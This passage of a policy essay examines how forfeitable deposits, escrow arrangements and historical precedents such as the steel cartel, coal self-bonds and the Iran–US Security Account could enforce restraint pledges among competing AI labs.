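Dividing the deposit equally among the three rivals solves this problem in the four-lab example, since the partner receives only a third of it, but equal division is not always enough. In one of Fligler's three-player games, a cheat loses 10 and the other two players get 5 each. One of them can return 2 to the cheat, leaving each of the pair with 8 instead of the 7 they would have had if everyone had cooperated.

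Fligler's solution is a "losing contract", in which a player who cheats gives up some of its own payoff and no other player receives it. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is a dominant strategy under Fligler's conditions. Under such a contract, no lab could profit directly from a forfeiture, but a lab could still falsely accuse a competitor to hurt it.

However, the labs might find it hard to destroy the money. After a breach, all four would be better off sharing a forfeited deposit than burning it. If they could jointly tell the escrow agent to release it, a lab considering a breach would expect them to do so. The agent would therefore need instructions that the signers could not change, even by unanimous agreement. Fligler acknowledges that losing contracts need an outside party that can collect what players give up, or at least ensure that no other player keeps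 it.

Paying forfeited deposits into a public fund seems the best compromise. No lab profits from an accusation, the money is still put to use, and the labs cannot cancel the penalty among themselves if the fund has its own legal right to the money. Because the fund gains when the adjudicator finds a breach, it should have no part in choosing the adjudicator. It should also support something the labs would not otherwise pay for. If the money went to safety research that a lab already planned to fund, losing its deposit would hurt that lab less.

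### When AI companies can choose whether to promise

If labs can choose whether to make a punishable promise, a lab that wants to race may decline to make one. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled this choice mathematically in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In the model, two companies race for a large prize and develop either safely or unsafely in each round. Safe development is slower and more expensive, but a company that wins through unsafe development may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

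Before the race, each company can commit to being safe, and the commitment takes effect only if both companies agree. If one of them breaks it, either the other company or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A company that punishes its rival also slows itself down. The model compares five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe member | Yes | Develops safely if the rival also commits, but never punishes |
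| Punisher | Yes | Develops safely if the rival also commits, and punishes a rival that cheats |
| Cheat | Yes | Develops unsafely despite its promise |
| Safe outsider | No | Always develops safely |
| Open racer | No | Always develops unsafely |

Safe members and punishers develop unsafely if their rival refuses to commit. Han and colleagues left out the punisher strategy when an institution does the punishing. They calculated how common each strategy would become in a population of 100 companies that tend to copy more successful competitors.

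The results depend on the risk of disaster. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. Two unsafe companies then do better than two safe ones if the risk is below about 33%. If the risk is above about 78%, unsafe development fails so often that companies learn to be safe without any agreement. Between these levels, both companies would do better if they were safe, but unsafe development tends to spread.

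Without commitments, strong punishment that takes little from the punisher suppresses unsafe development even at low risk, where fast innovation is desirable in the model. If punishing a rival takes a lot from the punisher, too much unsafe development remains in the dilemma range. Voluntary commitments reduce both problems. Open racers dominate when the risk is low, and nobody punishes them because they have promised nothing. Punishers are the largest group in the lower part of the dilemma range, and safe outsiders take over at higher risk. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing.

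Punishers do well in the dilemma range because their promise is conditional. If a racer openly refuses to commit, punishers race too, so the racer gains no advantage over them. An assurance contract that requires every lab to sign has the same effect.

Cheats can survive in the model if punishing them slows the punisher too much. A deposit could help because the cheat has paid in advance, so its rivals don't have to slow themselves down to punish it. But punishment in the model also takes away the cheat's lead. Strong punishment cuts its speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe company. A lab that forfeits a deposit loses money but keeps whatever it built by cheating.

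The model's definition of a desirable outcome is also narrow, because in the model a disaster harms only the company that took the risk. If a disaster could also harm the rest of society, unsafe development might be undesirable even when the risk is low. The case for not punishing companies that race openly would then be much weaker.

Han and colleagues study agreements between only two parties, which is the most important limitation for a restraint pledge. They expect their main conclusions to hold for larger groups but leave agreements among several companies to future work. A company that refuses to join a two-party agreement ends it, so it cannot free ride. In a group of four, a lab may be able to refuse while the other three go ahead, and deposits worked badly in that situation in Cherry and McEvoy's first experiment.

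Later research has only partly filled this gap. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models commitments run by a third party that can reward players who comply and punish those who do not, but each agreement still has two players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the AI race game from the human experiment to more than two companies. It changes the payoffs in each round but keeps the other rules, so the companies still cannot make binding promises.

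### The steelmakers who paid to break their quotas

Rival companies have agreed before to pay for exceeding a limit. The steelmakers of Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg founded the International Steel Cartel in 1926 to restrict production and support prices. A similar agreement today could well be illegal, but the cartel's members faced much the same incentives as signers of a restraint pledge, because each could gain by producing more while the others held back.

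Every quarter, the cartel's executive committee set a total tonnage and gave each national group a fixed percentage of it. A group that exceeded its quota originally paid $4 into a common fund for each extra ton, and one that fell short received $2 for each missing ton. The charges were more like fines than forfeited deposits because they rose with the excess tonnage.

According to Barbezat's *International Cooperation and Domestic Cartel Control*, the Germans paid the most in penalties, although less than newspapers reported at the time. Barbezat attributes the payments to growing export demand for German steel. The Germans apparently found it worthwhile to keep selling and pay the penalty, so the fine became a price for breaking the rules. A deposit would work the same way for a lab that stood to gain more by racing than it would forfeit.

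The penalties soon led to a renegotiation. By February 1927 the German representatives had resigned and the cartel seemed about to break up. A news cable in *The Iron Pact* (Otago Daily Times, 1927) reported that the Germans had withdrawn their resignations after the members revised the quotas. Germany would pay less into the common fund and in return promised to limit its exports to France. After 1928 the Germans had separate quotas for total production and for exports, and they paid their large penalties for exporting too much.

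The Germans could bargain in this way because the cartel needed their membership more than their fines. A lab that threatened to leave a restraint pledge early would be in a weaker position if its deposit was already in escrow and the contract treated leaving as a breach. Its rivals might still agree to reduce the penalty to keep the lab in, especially if they were entitled to the money.

The cartel could not hold its members together in the Depression, and there was little international coordination between 1930 and 1932. In 1933 the original members created a new export cartel with quotas and prices for individual products. Britain joined in 1935 and the United States in 1938. Barbezat found that the members coordinated most closely in this final period, and concluded that a successful cartel needs continuous compromise and new structures.

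AI development changes much faster than steelmaking did, so labs would probably need to revise their terms even more often. A series of short pledges, each with a new deposit, would let them do this without excusing any lab from a penalty it already owed.

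## How large would the deposit have to be, and who could put up the money?

In the four-lab example, a lab gains 15 by cheating, so if 80% of breaches lead to forfeiture, the deposit has to be at least 18.75. Converting that into dollars requires an estimate of what a head start in AI is worth. Nobody has measured this, but an economic model from November 2026 offers a starting point.

### A race for a prize

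Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal labs going through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

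A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner, but this leaves less time for safety research to make later models less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it, because customers can switch to a later model.

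| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50% research share. Gan then set how much a head start improves a lab's odds so that racing labs in the model would choose that share. The model also assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's value and that investors discount future money by 3% a year. The 69 months is the model's result for the pace that would maximize the labs' joint payoff.

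In the model, labs break a voluntary pledge to keep to that pace. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. At the common pace, one more month of delay lowers this sum by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make the month worthwhile for the labs as a group. A lab deciding for itself will wait another month only if the sum falls by 8.3 points, so it speeds up. About 7.5 of those points come from the contest for the prize, another 0.5 from the lab counting only a third of the hazard it adds, and the last 0.25 from the cost of waiting for its money. In this version of the model, a deposit therefore mainly has to offset the appeal of the prize.

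UChicago Harris (2026) describes a more hopeful model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which a lab that convincingly commits to slowing down leads its competitors to do the same. In Gan's model, if one lab drops to the common pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. Both results assume that the first lab keeps its word, which a deposit is meant to ensure.

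Gan's model does not fit every plausible case. It assumes that labs devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, but no degree of sensitivity to a head start makes them choose that share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the danger at full speed is below about 11.8%. The second limit matters because AI researchers' median estimates of the danger, in surveys that Gan cites, are only 5% to 10%, although those are not estimates for a full-speed race. When the danger is below that limit, labs would devote more than half of their computing power to capability research even if speed had no effect on who won.

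The model also has each lab choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so it cannot show how rivals would react if they discovered a breach.

### What is a head start worth?

In Gan's formula, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.078. A lab that is *L* months ahead of two equal rivals therefore wins the prize with probability 1.078ᴸ/(1.078ᴸ + 2), which is one in three with no lead and 55% with a 12-month lead.

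The figures below only illustrate what the formula implies, because Gan does not use it to calculate a deposit. They assume that the prize is worth $1 trillion and that a cheat keeps its lead even if caught.

| Lead from cheating | Chance of winning | Value of the lead | Deposit if 80% of breaches lead to forfeiture | Deposit if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 35.0% | $17 billion | $21 billion | $34 billion |
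| 3 months | 38.5% | $52 billion | $65 billion | $103 billion |
| 6 months | 44.0% | $106 billion | $133 billion | $212 billion |
| 12 months | 55.2% | $218 billion | $273 billion | $437 billion |

Catching a cheat after three months instead of twelve cuts the required deposit by about three-quarters. Raising the chance of forfeiture from 50% to 80% cuts it by less, so a sponsor with a limited monitoring budget should probably spend it on faster detection. A lab that skipped a single 60-day wait of the kind Amodei proposed would gain at most about two months, so the deposit would need to be about $43 billion.

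The $1 trillion is a guess, and every dollar figure rises or falls with it. Under Gan's assumptions, a prize of that size makes the three labs worth an average of about $667 billion each, but Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that Anthropic's IPO in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. If a typical lab were worth that much, the prize would be $2.25 trillion, and a three-month lead would require a deposit of about $146 billion. But if a head start mattered only half as much as Gan assumes, a 12-month lead would be worth no more than a six-month lead is in the table.

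The table also leaves out two effects. A lab that cheated would receive its winnings sooner, but at Gan's discount rate this adds only about 3% for a year's lead. It would also endanger itself. If the labs have agreed to take 30 months instead of 18 and one secretly goes at full speed, the chance that the labs avoid a catastrophe drops from 53% to about 41% in Gan's calibration. Allowing for both effects, the cheating lab's gain from its 12-month lead falls from $218 billion to roughly $43 billion.

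That would allow a much smaller deposit, but only if the lab believed in the danger. A lab that thought the risk was negligible would still expect to gain $218 billion or more. The deposit has to deter the least worried signer, so it is safer to ignore the danger when setting the amount.

A deposit that is large enough at first may become too small later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries while computing power keeps growing. In one example, a country that secretly resumes development at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that resumes after two years needs less than six. Cheating for the same few months therefore achieves more later in the pause, and inspectors have less time to detect it. In that example, cooperation remains worth the cost of monitoring for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring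 costs half as much. The paper concerns governments, but labs that paused while their data centers kept growing would have the same problem.

### Could a lab afford it?

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to check because it published its accounts before selling shares. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30. The share sale raised about $79 billion more, and purchases by partners and banks could bring the sale's total to $118 billion. So Anthropic could probably put up $65 billion in cash, but not $273 billion.

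Even $65 billion would compete with Anthropic's other bills. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of contracts for computing power, and Anthropic must pay 70% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's cash has to last until its revenue can cover these payments.

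Locking the money away is expensive too. If investors expect a return of 20% a year and the deposit earns 4% interest, a $65 billion deposit costs the lab about $10 billion a year. Anthropic's operating income in the first half of 2026 was only $1.6 billion, even before subtracting employees' stock pay. A three-month pledge with the same deposit would cost about $2.6 billion, which is much easier to justify to shareholders.

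The same deposit would be a heavier burden for a lab with less cash. But a poorer lab would gain as much from a head start as a rich one, so reducing its deposit would leave it with a reason to cheat. If the poorer lab could not raise the money, a pledge that requires every lab to join would fail.

These sums are far larger than any existing penalty for AI companies. The European Union's AI Act limits fines on developers of general-purpose models to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. A deposit to offset even a one-month lead would have to be about 20 times as large. European regulators can also restrict a model's access to the market, which might worry a lab more than the fine.

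### When money is not enough

Some labs may think winning is worth far more than $1 trillion. At $10 trillion, the deposit for a three-month lead would be nearly $650 billion, which no lab could put up in cash. Leaders who expected winning to bring lasting power, or who feared what a rival would do with that power, might not care about the money at all.

This is plausible. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A lab in that position could see restraint as a threat to its survival.

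*Who Can Say No?* argues that a contract is least likely to hold a lab to its pledge when the pledge matters most, because a lab that would lose a lot by stopping can withdraw, restructure or move its work to a country the contract does not reach. A deposit makes withdrawing expensive if the contract treats withdrawal as a breach. The contract would also have to cover the lab's subsidiaries and partners, or one of them could do the research while the lab kept its promise.

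The threat of a further penalty later would mean little to a lab that is close to failing, because it cannot lose more than it has. Its owners may not even mind losing the deposit. If the lab will go bankrupt unless it catches up, the deposit would otherwise go to its creditors, while a successful breach could save the shareholders' investment. A deposit therefore works best on labs that expect to do well even if they keep the pledge.

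### Shares and computing power as deposits

A lab could put up its own shares instead of cash. It would issue new shares to the escrow agent, who would transfer them to a public fund after a breach. This would leave the lab's cash free, and the penalty would grow if the lab cheated and won the prize. On Gan's assumptions, and with an 80% chance of forfeiture, a deposit of about 9% of the company would offset a three-month lead, and about 31% would offset a 12-month lead. These percentages are the same for a prize of $1 trillion or $10 trillion, as long as the prize makes up half of the industry's value.

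A deposit of shares would suit Anthropic better than Google, because 9% of Google would also be a claim on its search business. Share prices can also change quickly. Anthropic's rose sharply when trading began, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Shares in a failing lab would be worth almost nothing, so losing them would deter it even less than losing cash.

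Losing shares might not affect the people who decided to cheat. Dina reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The founders would stay in charge after a forfeiture, and other shareholders would bear much of the loss. The contract could require founders to deposit some of their own shares alongside the company's.

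Computing power is harder to pledge, but taking it away would directly undo a head start. Suppose a lab cheats for three months and, if caught, has to stop all capability research for just under four months. With an 80% chance of being caught, the lab loses on average about as much time as it gained, whatever the prize is worth. It could still serve its customers during the stop.

Labs rent much of their computing power, so their suppliers would have to agree in advance to restrict a very large customer. Tully lists Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers, and SpaceX also develops competing models. Someone would also have to check that the lab was not using the computing power meant for serving customers to do research.

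Whatever form the deposit takes, splitting a year-long pledge into four quarterly ones would cut the amount held at any one time from $273 billion to $65 billion, as long as inspectors caught any breach before the escrow agent returned the money.

### What coal companies' promises were worth

American coal mining shows what can happen when regulators accept a company's promise instead of its money. Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine. Before they start, they must provide a guarantee large enough for the government to do the work if they don't. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Congress's watchdog agency, describes three types:

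- a surety bond, in which the mining company pays another company, the surety, to guarantee the work;
- a collateral bond, backed by assets such as cash, government bonds or a claim on real estate;
- a self-bond, in which the mining company simply promises to pay the costs itself.

Regulators held $10.2 billion of these guarantees in 2017, 76% of it in surety bonds and 12% in self-bonds. Mining companies liked self-bonds because they cost nothing (Climate Home News, *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*). Only companies that passed a financial test could use them, and a company's self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

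These safeguards failed when the coal market collapsed. The country's three largest coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had $2.3 billion of self-bonds, according to *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by the campaign group WORC. Peabody and Arch did not meet the financial requirements themselves. Squillace's *Reclamation Liability under the Surface Mining Control & Reclamation Act (SMCRA)* quotes a government fact sheet explaining that their subsidiaries did, and that this was legal.

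The self-bonds also weakened the regulators' position. A lawyer quoted in HeraldNet's *Coal bankruptcies may leave taxpayers paying for clean up* said a bankruptcy judge can decide which creditors get paid and how much. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, noted that the companies could also argue that unless regulators let them keep self-bonding, they might have to liquidate and leave the public with the bill. In Wyoming, the three companies made deals that together promised $269 million against nearly $1.7 billion in liabilities, or about 16 cents on the dollar.

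Arch replaced its self-bonds with other guarantees when it reorganized, according to ABI, a bankruptcy association. Wyoming Public Media (2018) reported that the cleanup bill "nearly fell" on taxpayers. GAO advised Congress to abolish self-bonds, but Congress had not done so by February 2026. The mining industry opposed abolishing them, arguing that it would put a greater burden on sureties.

An AI lab would be offering a self-bond if it promised to pay a penalty after a breach without handing over any assets in advance. The promise would be worth least in a slump, when several labs might run short of money at once, as the coal companies did. A contract should therefore count only assets that the lab has already handed over. The lab's parent company should also sign it.

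Even proper guarantees can be too small. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 of them between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cost of restoring the land in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, while regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. It is also hard to collect more later. GAO describes a Utah regulator that held $445,000 for one mine and decided it needed another $195,000, but the operator had already filed for bankruptcy and never paid. These problems are likely to be worse for a restraint pledge, because engineers can estimate the cost of filling and replanting a pit much better than anyone can estimate the value of a lead in AI.

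### Who else could stand behind a lab?

If a lab cannot or will not lock up tens of billions of dollars, someone else might guarantee the money. The effect on the lab depends on who would ultimately pay.

| Backer | What triggers payment | Who bears the loss | Does it punish a broken pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety | The lab breaks its pledge | The surety at first, then the lab if the surety can recover the money | Yes, if the lab has to repay |
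| Investors in AI risk bonds | A harmful event defined in advance | The investors | No, it covers harm |
| Investors in AI catastrophe bonds | A disaster defined in advance | The investors | No, it covers harm, though unsafe labs pay more |
| Insurer of fines | Someone proves an offense | The insurer, which can raise the lab's premiums | Yes, but partly through the insurer |

A surety could guarantee a restraint pledge with a performance bond, which pays out if the lab breaks the pledge. Sureties normally have the right to recover their losses from the company they guaranteed, so the lab would still have a reason to comply. The lab would pay a fee instead of locking up the whole sum, and the surety would have a reason to investigate the lab before signing.

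The main obstacle is the amount. Surety bonds for American coal mines totaled $7.8 billion in 2017, less than an eighth of the $65 billion that a three-month lead would require. Several sureties would have to share the risk, and they would probably ask the lab for collateral, which would tie up the lab's own assets, the problem the sureties were supposed to solve. Whoever relied on the guarantee would also need to check that the sureties could pay, which GAO found coal regulators sometimes had trouble doing.

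Investors could instead put up the money by buying AI risk bonds. A developer would define a harmful event in advance, such as damage from an AI system that departed from its stated goals, and place the proceeds from the bonds in escrow. If the event occurred, the money would compensate victims. Otherwise, investors would get it back with interest. Independent auditors would rate how well each developer managed the risk, and investors would demand a higher return from developers with poor ratings.

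AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a similar bond, modeled on the catastrophe bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes, for disasters too large for ordinary insurers. It assumes investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want to be paid 10% to 14% a year for taking the risk. If five labs each paid about $10 million a year, they could pay for $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

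Neither bond would make a lab pay for breaking a restraint pledge. A lab could break its pledge for the whole period and owe nothing, as long as it caused no disaster. It could also keep its pledge and still trigger a payment because an older model caused harm.

The bonds could instead pay out when a lab broke its pledge, but then the investors would lose their money while the lab kept its head start, so the lab would have hardly any reason to keep its word. The lab wouldn't save much either. At 10% to 14% a year, $65 billion of investors' money would cost it $6.5 billion to $9 billion, compared with about $10 billion for using its own.

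A small bond of this kind might still be useful as a warning. If investors thought a lab had a 10% chance of breaking its pledge each year, the formula in AI Frontiers' proposal would put the annual payment at 50% to 70% of the sum covered. Other labs could watch the price of a rival's bond for signs that the rival was about to cheat, although investors might know little more than those labs did.

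Fine-insured bounties come closer to punishing the breach itself. The economist Robin Hanson proposed them as a general way to enforce the law. Whoever proves that someone committed an offense collects the fine, and everyone has to carry insurance that pays their fines. This gives insurers a reason to watch their customers and charge more to those who act suspiciously. If a government made it an offense to advance AI, an insurer might raise the premium for anyone who bought a lot of AI chips.

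The full scheme would need a law that made insurance compulsory, and insurers that could pay enormous fines. Dina reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Insurance would also make a fine less of a deterrent, unless the policy made the lab pay a large part of the cost or let the insurer restrict what the lab did.

Labs could adopt the bounty without the insurance. A contract could set aside 0.1% of any forfeited deposit for the employee who first reported the breach with good evidence. On a $65 billion deposit, the reward would be $65 million, enough to tempt almost anyone working on a secret training run. If the reward raised the chance of forfeiture from 50% to 80%, it would cut the deposit needed for a three-month lead from $103 billion to $65 billion. An employee could still agree to report the breach and return the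 reward to the lab, but the lab would recover only 0.1% of its deposit.

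## Who could hold the money?

Suppose the four labs have each agreed to hand over $65 billion, the deposit that would offset a three-month lead. Whoever holds the money must be able to do four things:

- keep it out of the lab's reach, even if all the signers later ask for it back;
- keep it safe if the lab goes bankrupt;
- resist a government that wants to release, freeze or spend it;
- pay it out when the adjudicator finds a breach, without hearing the case again.

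The holder must be just as reliable about returning deposits to labs that keep their word, or no lab will sign.

### What an escrow agent does

Escrow is routine in business. When one company buys another, the buyer often leaves part of the price with a bank for a year or so, in case the seller's accounts turn out to be wrong. The buyer, the seller and the bank sign an agreement that sets out how the bank will invest the money and which documents it needs before paying anyone. Usually the bank needs either a joint letter from the buyer and seller or a final ruling from a court or arbitrator.

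The agent only checks that a document looks genuine and matches the agreement, and then does what the document requires. It doesn't investigate who is right, and the agreement normally protects it from lawsuits unless it is dishonest or grossly negligent. Few banks would accept the modest fee if they also had to settle disputes.

If the two sides disagree, the escrow agent keeps the money until they settle or a court rules. It can also hand the money to a court and withdraw from the dispute, a procedure American lawyers call interpleader. Either way, payment is delayed, which would benefit a lab that had cheated, because it could contest the finding for years. In the four-lab example, a two-year wait raised the necessary deposit from 30 to 43.

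Banks already sell a product that avoids this delay. With a standby letter of credit, a bank promises to pay as soon as it receives certain documents. Unless there is fraud, the bank's customer generally can't block the payment by disputing the underlying deal, but can sue afterwards to recover the money. An escrow agreement for labs could likewise make the adjudicator's signed finding the only document needed for a forfeiture. It should leave out the usual joint letter, which would let the labs cancel a penalty among themselves.

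### Five possible holders

A large custodian bank is the obvious choice for a pledge among American labs. The biggest custodians hold tens of trillions of dollars of securities for clients, so they could handle $260 billion from four labs. The bank should hold government bonds in a separate trust rather than cash in an ordinary account, because American deposit insurance covers only $250,000 if the bank fails. The lab would keep only a right to get the bonds back if it complied, and if it went bankrupt, its creditors should be able to claim no more than that right. But a bank has to obey its own government, and it may earn much more from a lab's loans and share sales than from holding its bonds.

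A national treasury is unlikely to fail, and no lab could bully it. But officials could return the deposits if they decided that American labs had to race to stay ahead of China. They could also delay repaying a depositor they disliked. Iran paid into an American trust fund before its 1979 revolution, and the United States did not return the $400 million balance until 2016, along with about $1.3 billion as a compromise on the interest (Daily Sabah, 2016).

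An AI regulator that both held deposits and investigated breaches might also discourage companies from sharing information with it. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. It suggests that CAISI review safety and that a different agency enforce restrictions, but only on a written finding from CAISI. Similarly, the body that decides whether a company has breached its pledge should not hold the deposit.

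The Frontier Model Forum would be a poor holder because its member companies fund and run it. After a breach, they could change its rules or directors, much as the steel cartel reduced Germany's payments when Germany threatened to leave. Labs outside the Forum would also have to trust their competitors with the money. The Forum could still help draft the contract and choose a bank.

A smart contract would replace the agent with a program. The labs would send digital assets to an address on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, and the program would release them according to fixed rules. The assets wouldn't depend on a bank staying solvent, and no official could make an exception to the rules. But a program can't detect what happens inside a data center, so it needs an outside source, called an oracle, to report whether a lab cheated. For example, the contract might pay out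 once three of five named experts had signed a message confirming a breach. The labs would then have to trust the experts to report breaches correctly and not to lose their passwords.

People outside a smart contract can sometimes reverse or block its payments. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took digital currency worth about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger to reverse the theft. Labs would probably want to deposit digital dollars because their value is steadier than that of other digital currencies, but the companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them at a government's request.

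That leaves a central bank or international institution in a country with less at stake in the race. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which normally serves only central banks and international organizations, has held money of this kind. In August 2003 Libya began paying the bank $2.7 billion for the families of people killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie (Dawn, *Libya begins transferring Lockerbie compensation money*). The families were due $4 million for each of the 270 victims when the United Nations lifted its sanctions on Libya, another $4 million when the United States did so, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism (Fox News, 2015).

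The families received the first $8 million. But Libya took back about half a billion dollars while it was still on the terrorism list, according to Fox News' *Libya Withdraws Lockerbie Victims' Money*. The families did not receive most of the last installment until 2008, when it came from a separate $1.5 billion fund through the US Treasury, the Sun Journal reported. An escrow agreement for labs should therefore specify who gets the money if the final date passes without a decision. If the adjudicator is still investigating when the pledge ends, the holder should keep the deposit until there is a ruling.

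| Holder | Out of the lab's reach? | Safe if the lab goes bankrupt? | Resists its government? | Pays on a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian bank | Yes | Yes, in a well-drafted trust | No | Yes, if the agreement requires only the finding |
| Treasury or regulator | Yes | Probably | No, it is part of the government | Only if officials want to |
| Third-country central bank or institution | Yes, if the lab has no right to withdraw early | Probably | Best, with legal immunity | Yes, if the agreement requires only the finding |
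| Industry body | No | Only in a separate trust | No | Doubtful |
| Smart contract | Yes, unless the program has a flaw | Uncertain | Partly | Yes, once someone reports the breach |

A custodian bank is probably good enough for a pledge that covers only American labs. A pledge that governments might want to break needs a stronger arrangement, like the escrow that two hostile governments, the United States and Iran, set up in 1981.

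### The account that secured Iran's debts

In November 1979, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. The two governments settled the crisis in January 1981 through the Algiers Accords, with Algeria as intermediary. The text appears in Overheid.nl's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), a Dutch government record of the arrangements.

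The Accords used escrow twice. First, the United States moved about $8 billion of Iran's assets into escrow accounts. Algeria's central bank would order the money released once the Algerian government certified that the 52 American hostages had safely left Iran. Until then, either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If Iran canceled, or if the United States did and the hostages had not left within the 72 hours, the money would go back to the United States. The hostages flew out on January 20, the day after the agreement. Their departure was easy to check, unlike a secret training run.

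The second escrow, called the Security Account, lasted much longer and is closer to what labs would need. Many Americans had sued Iran over unpaid debts and seized property. The United States agreed to end those lawsuits and send the claims to a new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. In return, Iran left money behind to pay any awards. The account worked as follows:

1. In August 1981, the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iran's assets to a Dutch bank that the Dutch central bank managed. Of this, $1 billion went into the Security Account and the rest to Iran.
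2. The account was in the name of Algeria's central bank, which served as escrow agent and gave the instructions. The Dutch bank only held the money and carried them out.
3. When the Tribunal ruled for an American claimant, the account paid the award.
4. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly. This duty would end only when the Tribunal's president certified that all awards against Iran had been paid, and Iran would then get whatever was left.

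The Netherlands and the United States also agreed to protect the arrangement from their own courts. No creditor could seize the money in either country, and the Dutch bank was immune from most lawsuits over its role. The bank also could not invest the money in the United States or Iran.

The account did its main job of paying American claimants. The U.S. State Department's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal* reports about 4,700 private American claims and more than $2.5 billion in awards. The account started with $1 billion, so it relied on interest and on Iran's willingness to add money.

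*Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (1983) covers early disputes over who should receive the interest, pay the bank's fees and compensate the bank if someone sued it. The Tribunal decided that Iran could use the interest, which the bank kept in a separate account, to top up the main account.

Iran kept adding money for years, but after several large awards in November 1992 the balance fell to $253.6 million and Iran did not restore it. The United States filed a complaint the following year. Under a settlement recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), some money due to Iran went into the account instead, but the balance stayed below $500 million.

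Iran argued that it had left more than enough money because, by its count, only two private claims were still pending, for no more than $62 million before interest. It also complained that no country had ever had to give such a guarantee and that the United States had given none in return. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) rejected these arguments. The Accords required $500 million, whether or not a smaller sum would do, and nobody could know how much would be enough without first deciding all the remaining claims. But the Tribunal didn't order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply now that the matter was settled.

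Iran still did not pay. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Tribunal formally requested the money and acknowledged that it had no power to enforce its decisions. The United States had asked it to suspend Iran's claims until Iran paid, but the Tribunal said it could not do that either.

Money already held in the Netherlands continued to cover the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's awards through two decades of hostility, but further deposits depended on Iran's willingness to make them. If a contract among labs requires top-ups, a lab that misses one should therefore forfeit what it has already paid, a penalty that was not available to the Tribunal.

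Labs also lack Iran's reason for accepting the account. The United States had already frozen Iran's assets, so Iran could recover billions by letting $1 billion go into the account. The labs still have their money and would have to deposit it voluntarily.

### When Chinese labs join

If Chinese developers joined the pledge, a bank in New York would no longer be neutral. If Washington imposed sanctions on a Chinese lab, the bank would have to freeze that lab's deposit, even if the lab had kept the pledge. American labs would have similar doubts about a bank in Shanghai.

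Moving the money to a third country helps, but American sanctions can reach it there too. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Department Reaches Landmark $152 Million Settlement with Clearstream Banking, S.A* describes a Luxembourg company that paid $152 million to settle a case over securities it held for Iran's central bank through an account at an American financial institution. A holder for American and Chinese labs could reduce this risk by following the Algiers rule and investing in neither country. Both governments should also exempt the deposits from sanctions before any lab pays.

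Beijing might distrust a European holder because Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, much of it in Belgium, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. One answer is to divide control between two countries, as Algeria and the Netherlands did. A government that wanted to take the money would then need both to cooperate, but pressure on either could be enough to block a legitimate payment.

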